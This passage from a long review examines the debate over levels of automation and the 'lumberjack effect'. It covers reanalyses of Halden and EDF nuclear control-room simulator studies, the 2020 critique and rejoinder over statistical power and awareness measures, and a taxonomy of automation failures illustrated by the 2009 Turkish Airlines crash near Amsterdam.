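Kaber published his reflections on the commentaries in 2018. In March 2019 he returned to them in slides that sort the proposals by when a designer should use them. The slides cover nine of the commentaries but omit Jamieson and Skraaning's, which contains the explicit call to discard the levels, and Sheridan's, which contains his doubts about a science of function allocation.

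The table summarises Kaber's recommendations for each phase in the life of a system.

| Phase | Methods | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Endsley and Kaber's levels; Burns's work analysis; Cummings's framework; Endsley's oversight model; Wickens's degree of automation | Find feasible ways to divide the work and project their results |
| Detailed design | Kaber's descriptive levels; Cummings's framework; coactive design; Lee's network analysis; Wickens's degree of automation | Make more detailed projections, identify the automation's limits and plan for failures |
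| Development and testing | Coactive design; network analysis; Miller's shared mental models; Naikar's diagrams | Refine the design by observing people with prototypes |
| Operation | Shared mental models; Kirlik's analysis of adaptation; performance data | Observe actual behaviour and check the models' predictions |
| Disposal and next version | Coactive design; network analysis | Use the operating record to revise the design |

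Kaber conceded that the levels are not the only factor in design, that levels taxonomies may take too long to develop, and that they are not prescriptive. He also wrote that existing levels-based approaches do not address some of the constraints that Lee's network analysis could reveal. Designers rely mostly on other methods once a prototype exists.

He kept the levels for prediction in the two phases before that. At the concept stage, designers are to use Endsley and Kaber's original levels to "project system outcomes" and Wickens's degree of automation to consider failures and out-of-the-loop performance. An accurate prediction would be most useful in these two phases, because nobody can yet measure how people perform with the new system, but an inaccurate one is also hardest to detect then.

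As a safeguard, Kaber wants designers to check the models' predictions against performance once the system is operating and to use the results in future designs. For a car or an office system that changes every few years, these checks could gradually supply the data the models lack. This would take much longer in a nuclear plant, where serious failures are rare and redesign is slow, and a designer would want to check the predictions before the plant opened.

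Kaber gives no example of a team that followed the whole sequence, and he notes that some of the methods were still under development. He suggests that the output of one method could serve as the input to another, but errors in the first could then carry over to the second. If a team rejects a good design at the concept stage because the levels wrongly predict poor recovery, later prototype tests will not reveal the mistake, since the team will have built a different design.

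His own example in the slides is a prediction about cars. Early driver assistance deals with frequent, simple hazards and leaves the harder ones to the driver. Drivers then get less practice, so their ability to handle the harder hazards may decline. Kaber calls it a paradox of automation for safety when this ability declines faster than engineers can automate the response to those hazards.

This prediction depends on drivers losing skills faster than engineers automate the responses. Suppose that drivers can handle 100 kinds of harder hazard, and that each year they lose the ability to handle 10 of them while engineers automate the response to 5 of those 10. After four years, neither driver nor car can handle 20 of the kinds. If engineers automated all 10 each year, there would be none. Kaber gives no measurements of either rate and supports the prediction with an analogy to airliners with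 computerised cockpits. The remedies he recommends include Wickens's degree-of-automation approach, to take better account of how drivers decide and respond.

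## 2018 to 2019: the tests in nuclear control-room simulators

Kaber kept the levels as a way to predict how people will perform with a new design. The levels' strongest critics distrusted those predictions because of results from realistic simulators. In their April 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning presented four studies of nuclear control rooms as the reasons for their disillusionment. Three were done in HAMMLAB, a simulator laboratory at the OECD Halden Reactor Project in Norway, and one at the French electricity company EDF.

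Other researchers led the original studies between 1998 and 2009. Jamieson and Skraaning repeated the statistical analyses, looked for patterns across the studies and reinterpreted the results in light of later research. The data predate the 2014 meta-analysis, and the studies were not designed to test all four predictions of the lumberjack effect.

| Study | Simulator | What differed between sessions |
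|---|---|---|
| Start-up study, 2009 | HAMBO, Halden | Displays, staffing and difficulty, with automation always at a high level |
| Classification study, 1998 | NORS, Halden | Scenarios that experts judged to have high or low automation |
| French procedure experiment, 2002 | FITNESS, EDF | Degree of automation of the operating procedures |
| Halden procedure experiment, 2002 | HAMBO, Halden | Degree of automation of the operating procedures |

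### A plant that starts itself

In the 2009 study, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 per cent of reactor power. It handled the control tasks and basic monitoring while the plant was in a normal state, and the operators had to support it when something failed. They were not used to automation that ran a whole plant, and the researchers expected them to fall out of the loop.

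To find out when this happened, the researchers had a process expert press one button when a crew seemed to lose track of the plant and another when it caught up. They also looked for unusually poor awareness or task performance, and used video recordings, simulator logs and interviews with the operators. Experts then narrowed the possible cases down to 17 probable ones, compared with 127 cases in which the operators seemed to be in the loop, so about 12 per cent of the cases looked suspicious. After a closer analysis of the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

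This is evidence against the strong claim that a highly automated plant will regularly leave its operators lost. It is much weaker evidence about the lumberjack effect, which concerns the difference between more and less automation, because automation was high in every session. The 12 per cent rate would be an increase if crews running the same start-up by hand had looked lost in 5 per cent of cases, but an improvement if they had looked lost in 20 per cent.

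The procedure could also miss some cases. Operators who lose track of a plant while nothing is going wrong may have no task that would reveal it, and they may catch up before one arises. Because each round of filtering could only remove cases, later rounds could not recover any that had been missed.

The experiment also varied how transparent the automation was. Wickens and Endsley both expect good displays to protect awareness, so their models could explain the absence of harm in the sessions with transparent automation. The results from the sessions with less transparent automation are harder for them to explain.

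### Six scenarios and almost any classification

The Halden researchers designed the 1998 study on the belief that the level of automation and the work itself are so closely linked in real life that separating them in an experiment produces artificial results. They chose different realistic scenarios, some with high and some with low automation, and adjusted them to fit the design. An ordinary experiment would have run the same scenario with more and with less automation. The researchers also varied the scenarios' complexity. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed and classified six scenarios.

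Realism came at a price. If crews did worse in the highly automated scenarios, the cause could have been the automation or the events in those scenarios. Jamieson and Skraaning got ambiguous results when they reanalysed the data, and they wondered whether the three experts had classified the scenarios correctly. They tried to check the classification against the simulator's records of five kinds of automatic device:

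- **Interlocks** prevent certain actions in safety-critical situations.
- **Controllers** regulate quantities such as power, temperature and pressure.
- **Limitations** keep the plant within set operating values.
- **Protections** keep it within set safety-critical values.
- **Programs** switch groups of components on or off in a fixed sequence.

For each scenario, the researchers knew how many devices of each kind had been involved and for how long they had been active. They knew the same about manual replacements, in which operators did the work by hand. They tried several ways of calculating an index of automation from these data: subtracting the number of manual replacements from the number of controller, protection and program activities, doing the same with durations, combining counts with durations, leaving out manual work, and treating each kind of device separately.

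The choice of formula can change which scenario ranks as more automated. Suppose automatic devices activate 40 times in scenario A, for a total of 30 minutes, and 20 times in scenario B, for a total of 90 minutes. A is more automated by count and B by duration. Combining the two measures into one index requires deciding how many activations a minute is worth. B ranks higher only if a minute is worth more than a third of an activation.

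Using the real records, Jamieson and Skraaning could not match their calculations to the experts' original assessment, and they found that a scenario could be classified in almost any way. Their "pessimistic interpretation" was that the level of automation may be an abstraction with no basis in reality.

That conclusion goes further than the result supports, because the indexes measure how active the automatic devices were, whereas levels of automation describe how much authority a machine has over a function. A protection system that can shut down a reactor without operator approval has the same authority during normal operation as in an emergency, although it is active only in the emergency. Someone who uses the levels to describe a design can therefore reject the indexes without giving up the levels.

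The result is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to say how automated a whole control room is during a particular event. The lumberjack effect cannot be used to predict how performance will differ between two such events until someone has ranked them by degree of automation, and here the three specialists' ranking differed from those produced by a set of plausible formulas. The disagreement alone does not show whether the specialists or the formulas were wrong. Having a second team of experts classify the six scenarios without knowing the first team's answers could have shown whether people at least agree with each other.

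### The French procedure experiment

The other two studies were controlled experiments on operating procedures. Nuclear operators do much of their work by following written steps. A step might tell them to read a pressure, compare it with a limit and open a valve if the pressure is too high. A computerised procedure system can display the step, fetch the reading, make the comparison or operate the valve, so a designer can automate the same procedure to different degrees.

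Jamieson and Skraaning used the four stages from the 2000 model and a 2011 engineering standard for computerised procedures to describe the degree of automation of each version in both experiments. They therefore wrote these descriptions years after the operators had used the versions.

The slides give both 2001 and 2002 as the date of the French experiment. Routine performance was more efficient with automated procedures, F(2,10) = 6.80, p < .014. The F statistic compares the differences between conditions with the variation expected by chance, and the two numbers in brackets depend on how many conditions and people the test includes. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on performance after a failure, on awareness or on workload.

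The lumberjack effect predicts the better routine performance. The other three results were not statistically significant, but the sample was probably tiny. The numbers 2 and 10 fit an experiment in which six people each used three versions of the procedures. With six people, a comparison of two versions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the individual differences. The experiment could therefore have missed a considerable worsening in recovery.

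The slides describe the participants inconsistently. A table of results from complex work settings lists them as licensed nuclear plant operators, but a list of possible explanations for the null results describes them as mostly engineers "rather than licensed operators". The second description is more likely to be right, because it is specific and Jamieson and Skraaning used it to account for a result. The table's description matches the one for the Halden experiment in the next row word for word, so they may have copied it. The table in their published 2018 commentary omits the French experiment.

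The meta-analysis included few professionals. If most of the participants in the simulator experiment were engineers, the experiment adds little evidence about professionals, because the participants were not doing their usual job, even though the simulator was realistic.

Jamieson and Skraaning mentioned other possible reasons for the missing effects. The participants worked alone, although control rooms have crews. They also did not have to use the computerised procedures, so someone assigned to an automated version may have relied on it very little. A Halden report had already concluded that measuring the effect of procedure automation would take more sensitive and valid measures. Jamieson and Skraaning also asked whether harm might begin only above a threshold that these versions did not reach.

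### The Halden procedure experiment

The second procedure experiment is the most important of the four studies because it tested professional crews and compared several degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning published it in *Human Factors* as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. The paper appeared online in July 2019 and in print in June 2020, by which time the data were 17 years old.

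Eight crews of three licensed operators worked in a full-scope simulator. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing support from COPMA (Computerized Procedures Manual), a computerised procedure system. Converse (1995), in *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)*, had examined how an earlier version affected the performance and mental workload of eight two-person teams of licensed operators.

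The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, whose valves open to release excess pressure. In each of the four scenarios, a valve failed to close. The scenarios differed in which valve stuck and why. The crew had to notice the problem and deal with it while the procedure system went on working.

The researchers took six measures:

- **Response time:** how long the crew took to respond.
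- **Task performance:** a score from OPAS, Halden's system for assessing how well operators carry out the actions that a scenario calls for.
- **Situation awareness:** a questionnaire called IPAQ.
- **Workload:** the operators' own ratings.
- **Cooperation with the automation:** the operators' own ratings.
- **Out-of-the-loop performance:** the operators' ratings of how much difficulty they had in carrying out the procedure.

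In the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ), operators judged after each scenario whether each of eight process parameters, such as temperatures or pressures, had been important. The idea is that someone who understands a situation knows which readings matter. A questionnaire at the end does not interrupt the crew, unlike freezing the simulation, as Endsley and Kaber did in the targeting experiment. But an operator who was confused when the valve stuck and worked out the problem ten minutes later could still answer every question correctly.

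### The results

More automation had no detectable effect on response time, task performance or workload. The other three measures changed:

| Measure | Direction with more automation | F(3,63) | p on the slides | p recalculated from F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness (IPAQ) | Better | 2.68 | .05 | .054 |
| Cooperation with the automation | Worse | 14.69 | .01 | below .001 |
| Out-of-the-loop performance | Worse | 5.12 | .00 | .003 |

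The null results for response time and task performance are the most relevant to safety. According to the lumberjack effect, crews with more automation should have responded later or less well, but Jamieson and Skraaning found no sign of this. Wickens and colleagues later objected that eight crews may be too few to detect a difference and that the automation never failed.

Jamieson and Skraaning had considered some objections themselves. Each crew met a different scenario in each condition, so differences between the scenarios added noise that could have hidden an effect. They answered that other HAMMLAB experiments with very similar methods had found the effects they tested for. This shows that experiments there can detect some effects, but an experiment sensitive enough to detect a large effect of one factor can still miss a smaller effect of another.

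Workload did not drop, which is surprising on any theory. Perhaps watching the procedure system took as much effort as following the steps by hand. Or the stuck valve may have caused most of the workload, so automating the procedure would have made little difference.

### How strong is the rise in awareness?

The awareness result is the only one of the six that directly contradicts a prediction of the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning listed it first in the abstract of the 2019 paper, but the published numbers need some clarification.

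Next to the F of 2.68, the slides give an effect size of .30. The effect size is partial eta squared, the share of the variation that the conditions account for when one leaves aside the other factors in the analysis. For a test with 3 and 63 degrees of freedom, it follows from F:

η² = 3*F* / (3*F* + 63).

The formula gives .41 for cooperation and .20 for out-of-the-loop performance, which match the slides. For awareness it gives 8.04/71.04 = .11. In a footnote to their 2018 commentary, Jamieson and Skraaning attribute the figure of .30 to a different test, a linear contrast, which checks whether scores rise in a straight line from the manual condition to the most automated one.

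The two tests give different impressions of the same data. The overall test checks for any difference among the four averages, and its p-value of .054 is just above the usual .05 threshold. The linear contrast checks only for a linear trend and is more likely to detect one. If the contrast has 1 and 21 degrees of freedom, as the 63 in the overall test suggests, an effect size of .30 corresponds to an F of 9 and a p-value of about .007. Testing for a trend is reasonable here because the lumberjack effect is about a trend. But the usual form of the contrast assumes that the four conditions are equally spaced, and nobody has shown that they were.

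The researchers seem to have treated the operators' answers as 24 independent pieces of evidence, since 24 operators in three crew positions and four conditions give (24 − 3) × (4 − 1) = 63 degrees of freedom. But three colleagues who have just dealt with the same stuck valve, and talked about it throughout, are likely to give similar answers. If they do, the real p-values are higher than the calculated ones. The cooperation ratings have a wide margin for this kind of error, but the awareness result has very little.

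The result looks even stronger in the table comparing it with the experiments in the meta-analysis, where Jamieson and Skraaning gave it a Kendall's tau of 1. They wrote that they had followed the meta-analysts' ranking method, under which four conditions can score 1 only if all six pairs differ significantly and in the same direction. That is very unlikely when the overall test is borderline. If only the most automated condition had differed from the rest, for example, tau would have been 3/√18, or .71. The score of 1 seems to reflect the upward trend rather than the ranks the method calls for.

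There is also some doubt about what the higher IPAQ scores measured. Jamieson and Skraaning defended IPAQ on the grounds that its scores had varied with the scenario and that it had worked well in another HAMMLAB experiment, on teamwork and task management. This suggests that the answers are not just noise. Wickens and colleagues replied that knowing that a valve matters is different from knowing whether it is open.

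The procedure system may have directed the operators' attention to the relevant parameters, or left them more time to think about those parameters, which would fit the awareness results of the targeting experiment. Neither experiment implies that people with more automation were quicker to notice a change.

### What the operators thought

With more automation, the operators rated their cooperation with it as worse and reported more difficulty carrying out the procedure. These are the clearest statistical results in the experiment, and the effect on cooperation is by far the largest.

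Jamieson and Skraaning gave the ratings little weight because neither performance measure had got worse. This is defensible because people often misjudge their own performance, and operators used to paper procedures may dislike a new system without being any less safe with it. The lumberjack effect also concerns how people perform when automation fails, whereas the ratings describe how they felt while it was working.

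But the ratings may still be relevant. Licensed operators know what it is like to be in control of a plant, and they may notice that they are losing track of a procedure before it slows them down. They may also have compensated by working harder, which would explain why neither performance nor workload fell. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The overall tests also do not show whether the difficulties grew with each added degree of automation or appeared as soon as the crews stopped working manually.

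Jamieson and Skraaning drew a stronger conclusion from these results in the body of their paper than in its abstract. In the abstract, they advise practitioners to be cautious about applying predictions from simple work to complex work, and ask researchers to invest more in testing those predictions. The evidence supports that advice. In the body, as Wickens and colleagues quote it, they write that the results "fail to provide any support for the lumberjack model". The results do not support the model's predictions about performance, but the operators' reports of being out of the loop are consistent with its proposed mechanism.

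### One result in two columns

Jamieson and Skraaning classified the performance result in two different ways. In their 2018 commentary and in the slides, they entered it as a zero under routine performance and left the column for return-to-manual performance blank. In the 2019 paper, they reported that the expected effects on failure performance had not appeared and said they had not measured routine performance.

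The experiment had not changed, but its scenarios may explain how the same zero could appear under both headings. The crews' response times and task scores come from sessions in which a relief valve stuck open while the procedure system worked normally. The sessions were therefore routine in terms of the automation, but the crews were dealing with a plant failure.

The later description fits the measurements better, because a crew's response to a stuck valve does not measure how efficiently it completes an ordinary test. The zero in the 2018 table should therefore not count as evidence that automation brought these crews no routine benefit. It does not belong in the return-to-manual column either, because that column is for complete breakdowns of the automation, and the Halden crews still had their procedure system. The result is evidence about the lumberjack effect only if a stuck valve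 counts as a failure of the automation that was guiding the crew through the test.

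## 2020: was it a proper test? The critique and the rejoinder

In June 2020 the journal *Human Factors* published the Halden procedure experiment together with a critique and a rejoinder. Wickens, Onnasch and Manzey, three of the four researchers behind the 2014 meta-analysis, wrote the critique with Angelina Sebok. They raised five objections to the conclusion that the lumberjack effect "has little to offer designers" of complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and did not soften their conclusions. In 2024 Endsley and Shayne Loft, an experimental psychologist at the University of Western Australia, took up the same points, and Jamieson and Skraaning replied again in more detail.

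### A stuck valve or a failed aid

The experiment varied how far a computer automated the crews' procedures, but the failure occurred in a relief valve. Wickens and colleagues argue that a proper test needs the procedure system itself to fail, for example by stopping, suggesting a wrong step, or failing to alert the operator to a critical state of the relief system. Because the procedure system kept working, they do not accept the crews' unchanged performance as evidence against the lumberjack effect.

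Jamieson and Skraaning's later description of the scenario makes the distinction between the valve and the aid less clear. Each scenario began with a periodic test of about 30 minutes, in which 16 pilot valves opened and closed. The procedure system sent a reset signal that should have closed the relief valves. When one stayed open, the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step, and the automation could not proceed. The crew was supposed to close a separate block valve instead. A disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown each activated the relief system again, and both times the crew had to deal with the stuck valve.

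Endsley largely agreed with the other four objections but rejected this one. She thought the stuck valve was representative of many automation failures. In *The lumberjack analogy of automation dependence*, Wickens himself lists a stuck hydraulic valve among the hardware failures that count as automation failures. He may have meant a valve inside the automated system, whereas the Halden valve belonged to the plant that the system was testing.

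The experiment was therefore a partial test. Operators who had let the computer run the procedure could have been slower to work out why it had stopped, and the researchers detected no such delay. But the computer never misled anyone, and the stop itself was a sign that something was wrong. The Halden result provides little evidence about aids that mislead people, like those in the experiments by Sarter and Schroeder and by Rovira and her co-authors.

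### Knowing what matters and knowing what is happening

Operators with more automation scored higher on IPAQ, the questionnaire about which process parameters had been important. Wickens and colleagues doubt that IPAQ measures the awareness operators need in a failure. An operator who takes over has to know whether a valve is open now, whether the procedure has run as intended, and if not, what went wrong. They point to SAGAT (Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique), in which researchers freeze the simulation and ask operators about its current state. They also suspect that IPAQ partly measures general knowledge of the plant, because an experienced operator might know which parameters matter without having followed events.

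However, general knowledge cannot easily explain the result. Every operator worked under all four conditions and brought much the same knowledge to each. That knowledge could have hidden a difference by keeping all the scores high, but it would not make scores rise with automation. The objection that importance differs from current value is harder to answer.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the criticism "seems disingenuous", because the meta-analysis had included indirect measures of awareness. One of these was whether people followed an aid's wrong advice, although Wickens and colleagues describe the awareness measures in the meta-analysis as taken before the failure. Wickens and colleagues did hold IPAQ to a stricter standard than their own evidence, but IPAQ still doesn't measure what operators knew about the current state of the plant. If indirect measures are too weak to count,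 the evidence is weaker both for the rise in awareness at Halden and for part of the decline that the meta-analysis reported.

Endsley also objected that operators filled in IPAQ only at the end, when a confused crew could have caught up. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve came up repeatedly in the scenario, so operators did not have to recall an isolated event. But the repetition also gave a confused crew more chances to catch up before the questionnaire.

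Loft shared the doubts about IPAQ, although he recognised that pausing a realistic simulation is often difficult and unpopular. The Halden researchers had developed IPAQ for that reason. They had earlier used eye tracking to measure how much attention operators paid to the parts of the displays that experts considered important. In two studies, the eye-tracking scores correlated moderately (about .5 in absolute value) with scores from a method that freezes the simulation. Scoring the recordings by hand took too much work, so the researchers designed IPAQ to keep the focus on important parameters with less work. Operators rated each parameter from 1 to 6, and the researchers reduced each answer to agreement or disagreement with the experts.

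The correlations support the eye-tracking method. To support IPAQ in the same way, researchers would have to give crews both IPAQ and questions about current values, then check whether crews who do well on one also do well on the other.

The critics also assume that awareness of current values determines how well people respond to a failure. In a 2019 review of the link between awareness and performance, Endsley asked whether *any* awareness measure in a study predicted *any* performance measure. That standard is easy to meet, because a study with three measures of each kind has nine chances to find a link. If none of the measures were related and the nine tests were independent, 37 per cent of such studies would find at least one link at the 5 per cent level.

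Endsley had another explanation in case the rise in awareness was real. Automation can free attention and improve awareness at first, but the benefit disappears when other tasks compete for the operator's time. She thought the Halden crews had no competing tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning called this "grossly incorrect", since the crews had to watch for new deviations while they dealt with several problems that built up in parallel. If they are right, her explanation does not fit the experiment. A fairer test would compare crews using the same automation with and without a competing task.

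### The operators' own ratings

The Halden operators reported more difficulty carrying out the procedure and worse cooperation with the system when there was more automation. Wickens and colleagues say that these ratings are the most relevant to the research question, and that Jamieson and Skraaning gave them too little weight because the ratings did not fit their argument. They also ask why researchers would collect such ratings if they are of no use to designers.

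Jamieson and Skraaning later answered that there would be no reason to run experiments if researchers trusted operators' opinions blindly. They said the lumberjack effect makes no prediction about how well operators feel they are working with a machine. The ratings could also reflect unfamiliarity with the system, a dislike of automation or the experimenters' influence.

These are reasonable cautions, but Jamieson and Skraaning also rely on operators' ratings of their own workload when they count the lack of any change in workload against the lumberjack effect. They can still argue that the theory predicts lower workload and does not predict worse cooperation, but they cannot reject other ratings simply because they are subjective.

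In 2020 they also complained that the literature doesn't make clear whether being out of the loop causes lost awareness, results from it, is the same thing, or just occurs alongside it. If the two are the same thing, the operators' awareness got worse according to one questionnaire and better according to another, and each side in the dispute trusts the questionnaire that supports its position.

Loft thought the negative ratings were a critical finding. Experienced operators manage their own workload by postponing or dropping tasks, which requires them to judge how much capacity they have left. Their ratings may have been a sign that they could not have handled one more problem, even though they coped with the ones they had. Researchers could check this by adding tasks until performance breaks down and seeing whether it breaks down sooner with more automation. To check whether the ratings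 were negative only because the system was unfamiliar, they could collect them again after crews had used it for several months.

### What eight crews can show

A null result can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will find a significant result if there is an effect of a given size. Wickens and colleagues argue that the experiment may have had too little power with eight crews, and that researchers who claim there is no effect have a duty to provide enough power and to report it.

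A simple example illustrates the problem. It is not a reanalysis of the Halden data. Suppose that eight crews each handle a stuck valve twice, once with little automation and once with a lot, and that researchers compare the two response times. The difference varies from crew to crew with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. With a two-tailed test at the 5 per cent level, the chances of detecting a delay are as follows:

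| True average delay with more automation | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 23% |
| 24 seconds | 50% |
| 35 seconds | 80% |

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 15-second delay, the researchers would need 34 crews.

A null result from eight crews can still be informative. If the average difference in this example were exactly zero, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 25 seconds faster to 25 seconds slower. That would be good evidence against a delay of a minute but would not rule out a delay of 15 seconds. Whether that is reassuring depends on how quickly a problem in the plant becomes serious.

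Jamieson and Skraaning objected to calculating power after an experiment from the effect it found. They are right, because that calculation only restates the p-value. A result that just reaches the 5 per cent threshold always corresponds to a power of about 50 per cent, and a weaker result to less. But they could have answered the critics' request by calculating power for an effect that would matter in a control room, such as a 15-second delay.

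They accepted that statistical power may have been somewhat low for response time and task performance, and they reported a larger analysis that added comparable data from two more test scenarios in the same series of experiments. The degree of automation again had no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They gave the power of the new analysis as .94.

This is their best answer to the objection, and Endsley did not address it when she repeated the criticism in 2024. Its strength depends on what size of effect the .94 applies to. In a large sample, a test with a 94 per cent chance of detecting one effect has only about a 42 per cent chance of detecting an effect half as big. If the extra scenarios came from the same eight crews, they would help measure each crew more precisely but would not show how much other crews differ. The high p-values do not settle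 the matter either, because a p-value of .78 does not mean there is a 78 per cent chance that automation made no difference.

Repeating the failure may also have hidden an effect. Endsley pointed out that after the first stuck valve, another would hardly have surprised the crews. Each crew worked under the four conditions in random order, so on average only two of the eight crews met their first stuck valve under any given condition. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the solution never became routine. Some crews found the block valve and others did not, and they varied considerably in when they used it and how fast. The task had therefore probably not become too easy to reveal a difference, but such large variation can also make a difference harder to detect.

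Wickens and colleagues also complain that Jamieson and Skraaning attached caveats to studies that supported the lumberjack effect but not to those that contradicted it. The small samples in the other realistic experiments give this complaint some weight. Cummings and Mitchell's experiment was small, and Calhoun's drone experiment had only six participants, according to Endsley. Metzger and Parasuraman tested 20 air traffic controllers, who tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the difference was not significant (p = .14). Jamieson and Skraaning reasonably objected to treating such trends as real effects, but it would be just as wrong to treat them as evidence of no effect.

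### Bayes factors

Loft proposed using Bayes factors to analyse future experiments and the existing ones with professionals. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. If the data are six times as probable when automation has no effect as when it has one, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is 6. Unlike an ordinary significance test, it can measure support for the absence of an effect. On the scale Loft cites, a value above 3 is weak evidence, above 5 moderate, above 10 strong and above 100 very strong.

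To calculate a Bayes factor, one has to specify how large the effect would probably be if it existed. In the example with the eight crews, suppose someone expects effects in either direction with a typical size of *r* standard deviations (formally, a normal distribution centred on zero). If *n* crews show an average difference of exactly zero, and one treats the standard deviation as known, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is

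√(1 + *n* × *r*²).

For someone who expects effects of around 30 seconds, *r* is 1 and eight crews give a Bayes factor of √9 = 3, so even a perfect null result only just reaches the threshold for weak evidence. Strong evidence would take about 100 crews. For someone who expects effects of around 9 seconds, *r* is 0.3 and the Bayes factor is 1.3, which is almost no evidence.

Jamieson and Skraaning called Bayesian methods a compelling alternative but worried that the choice of prior expectations can be subjective and lead to ambiguous results. The example supports their concern, since the same data give 3 or 1.3 depending on the prior. Defenders and critics of the lumberjack effect could reduce the problem by each stating the effect size they expect before an experiment begins. The calculation would then show whether the result should change either side's mind, though it would not make up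 for a shortage of crews.

### Are the effects trivially small?

Jamieson and Skraaning also replied in 2020, according to Loft, that they saw no logical reason to dismiss null findings as uninformative, particularly because they suspected that the effects outside the laboratory were trivially small. The claim that the effects are trivially small is more modest than the claim that they do not exist, and more useful to a designer, who can ignore an effect too small to matter.

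But it does not make a small experiment adequate, because smaller effects take more crews to distinguish from zero. Eight crews would probably produce a null result whether the true delay was 2 seconds or 15. The meta-analysis also cannot show that effects shrink outside the laboratory, because it converted the sizes of the laboratory effects into ranks.

To test the claim, researchers would first have to define a trivial effect, for example by asking how long a crew can leave a relief valve open before the loss of coolant becomes serious. They would then need an experiment precise enough to rule out anything larger. If crews' differences again have a standard deviation of 30 seconds and average zero, 18 crews would be enough to rule out a delay of more than 15 seconds, but ruling out more than 5 seconds would take about 140. They would also have to test failures of the automation itself,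 since an effect that is trivial when a valve sticks might not be when the computer gives wrong instructions.

A comparison with students would show whether professionals are less affected. Both groups would need to use the same aids on a task simple enough for students to learn, with response times measured in seconds. If more automation delayed students by 20 seconds and professionals by 2, that would directly support Jamieson and Skraaning's suspicion.

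### The missing routine measure

Because Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure routine performance, Wickens and colleagues conclude that the experiment could not fully evaluate the trade-off.

How serious this is depends on how one reads the failure prediction. The stricter reading concerns only the score after a failure, so researchers can test it without measuring routine performance. They do need that measure to test the weaker reading, which is about the size of the drop, and the Halden results are compatible with a bigger drop for crews with more automation.

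Jamieson and Skraaning say their critique concerns the direct effects of automation on each outcome. This fits the stricter reading, which Wickens and his co-authors tested in 2014. Only eight of the 18 experiments in their meta-analysis had scores for both sides of the trade-off, routine performance and performance after a breakdown. If experiments with only one side were worth including there, the Halden experiment can also count as evidence about the side it measured. But it cannot show whether these crews gained anything in routine work to weigh against a loss.

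### What both sides accept

Wickens and colleagues agree with Jamieson and Skraaning that the meta-analysis had a shortage of professionals in realistic settings, and they call this an "obvious drawback". They describe whether the lumberjack effect holds in a control room as an open issue, call the existing evidence ambiguous and, like *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, encourage more studies of the same sort.

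The two sides disagree about what to assume in the meantime. Wickens and colleagues note that aviation accident and incident reports often cite the variables in their model as potential causes. These reports show that trained crews can lose track of an automated system. But they cover flights on which something went wrong, so they cannot show whether crews lose track more often with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *The Harder They Fall?*, continue to caution designers that evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work is lacking. A designer who accepts this warning still has no evidence that more automation is safe when it fails, because the procedure system at Halden never gave its crews a wrong instruction.

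## 2021 to 2026: what counts as an automation failure, and what newer studies add

The disagreement over the Halden experiment was partly about what "automation failure" means. Wickens and colleagues held that a stuck relief valve was not a failure of the procedure system. Skraaning and Jamieson answered in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), arguing that researchers define the term too narrowly or too broadly, and that both mistakes limit what models of human performance can explain. They also proposed a taxonomy of failures. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published the article in a special issue with fifteen commentaries and a rejoinder.

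### Three kinds of failure

The taxonomy classifies failures by their mechanism. In the rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson describe a mechanism as a characteristic way in which components, software and people work badly, alone or together. They distinguish it from the root cause of an accident and from the operators' response. The three main categories are:

- **Elementary automation failures:** a single automated function stops or gives poor output, for example because it loses power, its hardware breaks or its program contains an error.
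- **Systemic automation failures:** a function goes wrong because of the sensors, equipment or other automatic systems around it. A controller may apply sound rules to a false reading, or compensate for a broken component so well that nobody notices the fault.
- **Human-automation interaction breakdowns:** the design does not suit the people who use it. The automation may enter a mode they do not expect, mislead them or have too much authority.

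Slips and misconceptions by people and organisations form a separate group. For example, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 accidentally deactivated an automatic system.

### A false reading on the approach to Amsterdam

In February 2009, Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737, was approaching Amsterdam when one of its two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, gave a false reading of −8 feet. The autothrottle relied on that altimeter. It is programmed to cut thrust to idle just before touchdown, and the false reading triggered this while the aircraft was still well above the ground.

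The autopilot raised the nose to keep the aircraft on its descent path, and the speed fell. The crew reacted too late, and the aircraft crashed short of the runway, killing nine people.

The autothrottle followed its program, and idle thrust would have been right for an aircraft about to touch down. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore count the accident as a systemic failure, in which automation worked as intended but in conditions its designers had not planned for. They also count it as an interaction breakdown, because the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode.

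In a human factors report on the accident, Dekker (2023) calls what happened to the crew an "automation surprise". The captain was an instructor with close to 11,000 hours on the Boeing 737. Dekker argues that if such training and experience could not protect a crew, few other airlines can feel safe. After the accident, the manufacturer in effect told crews to mistrust the machine, watch it more closely and intervene earlier. Dekker objects that a single failure could still lead to an accident.

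The case shows that experienced professionals can lose track of what automation is doing. It is weaker evidence that more automation makes recovery harder, because it offers no comparison with less automation. If the crew had been controlling thrust manually, the false reading would not have reduced it, and they would have had nothing to recover from.

### Did the Halden experiment test the effect?

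Whether an event counts as an automation failure depends on the definition. The table applies three definitions to the Amsterdam accident and the stuck valve at Halden.

| What counts as an automation failure | Flight 1951 | Halden valve |
|---|---|---|
| Only a breakdown inside the automated function | No: the autothrottle followed its program | No: the procedure system kept working |
| Also trouble that reaches sound automation from sensors or equipment | Yes | Yes: the open valve prevented the next step |
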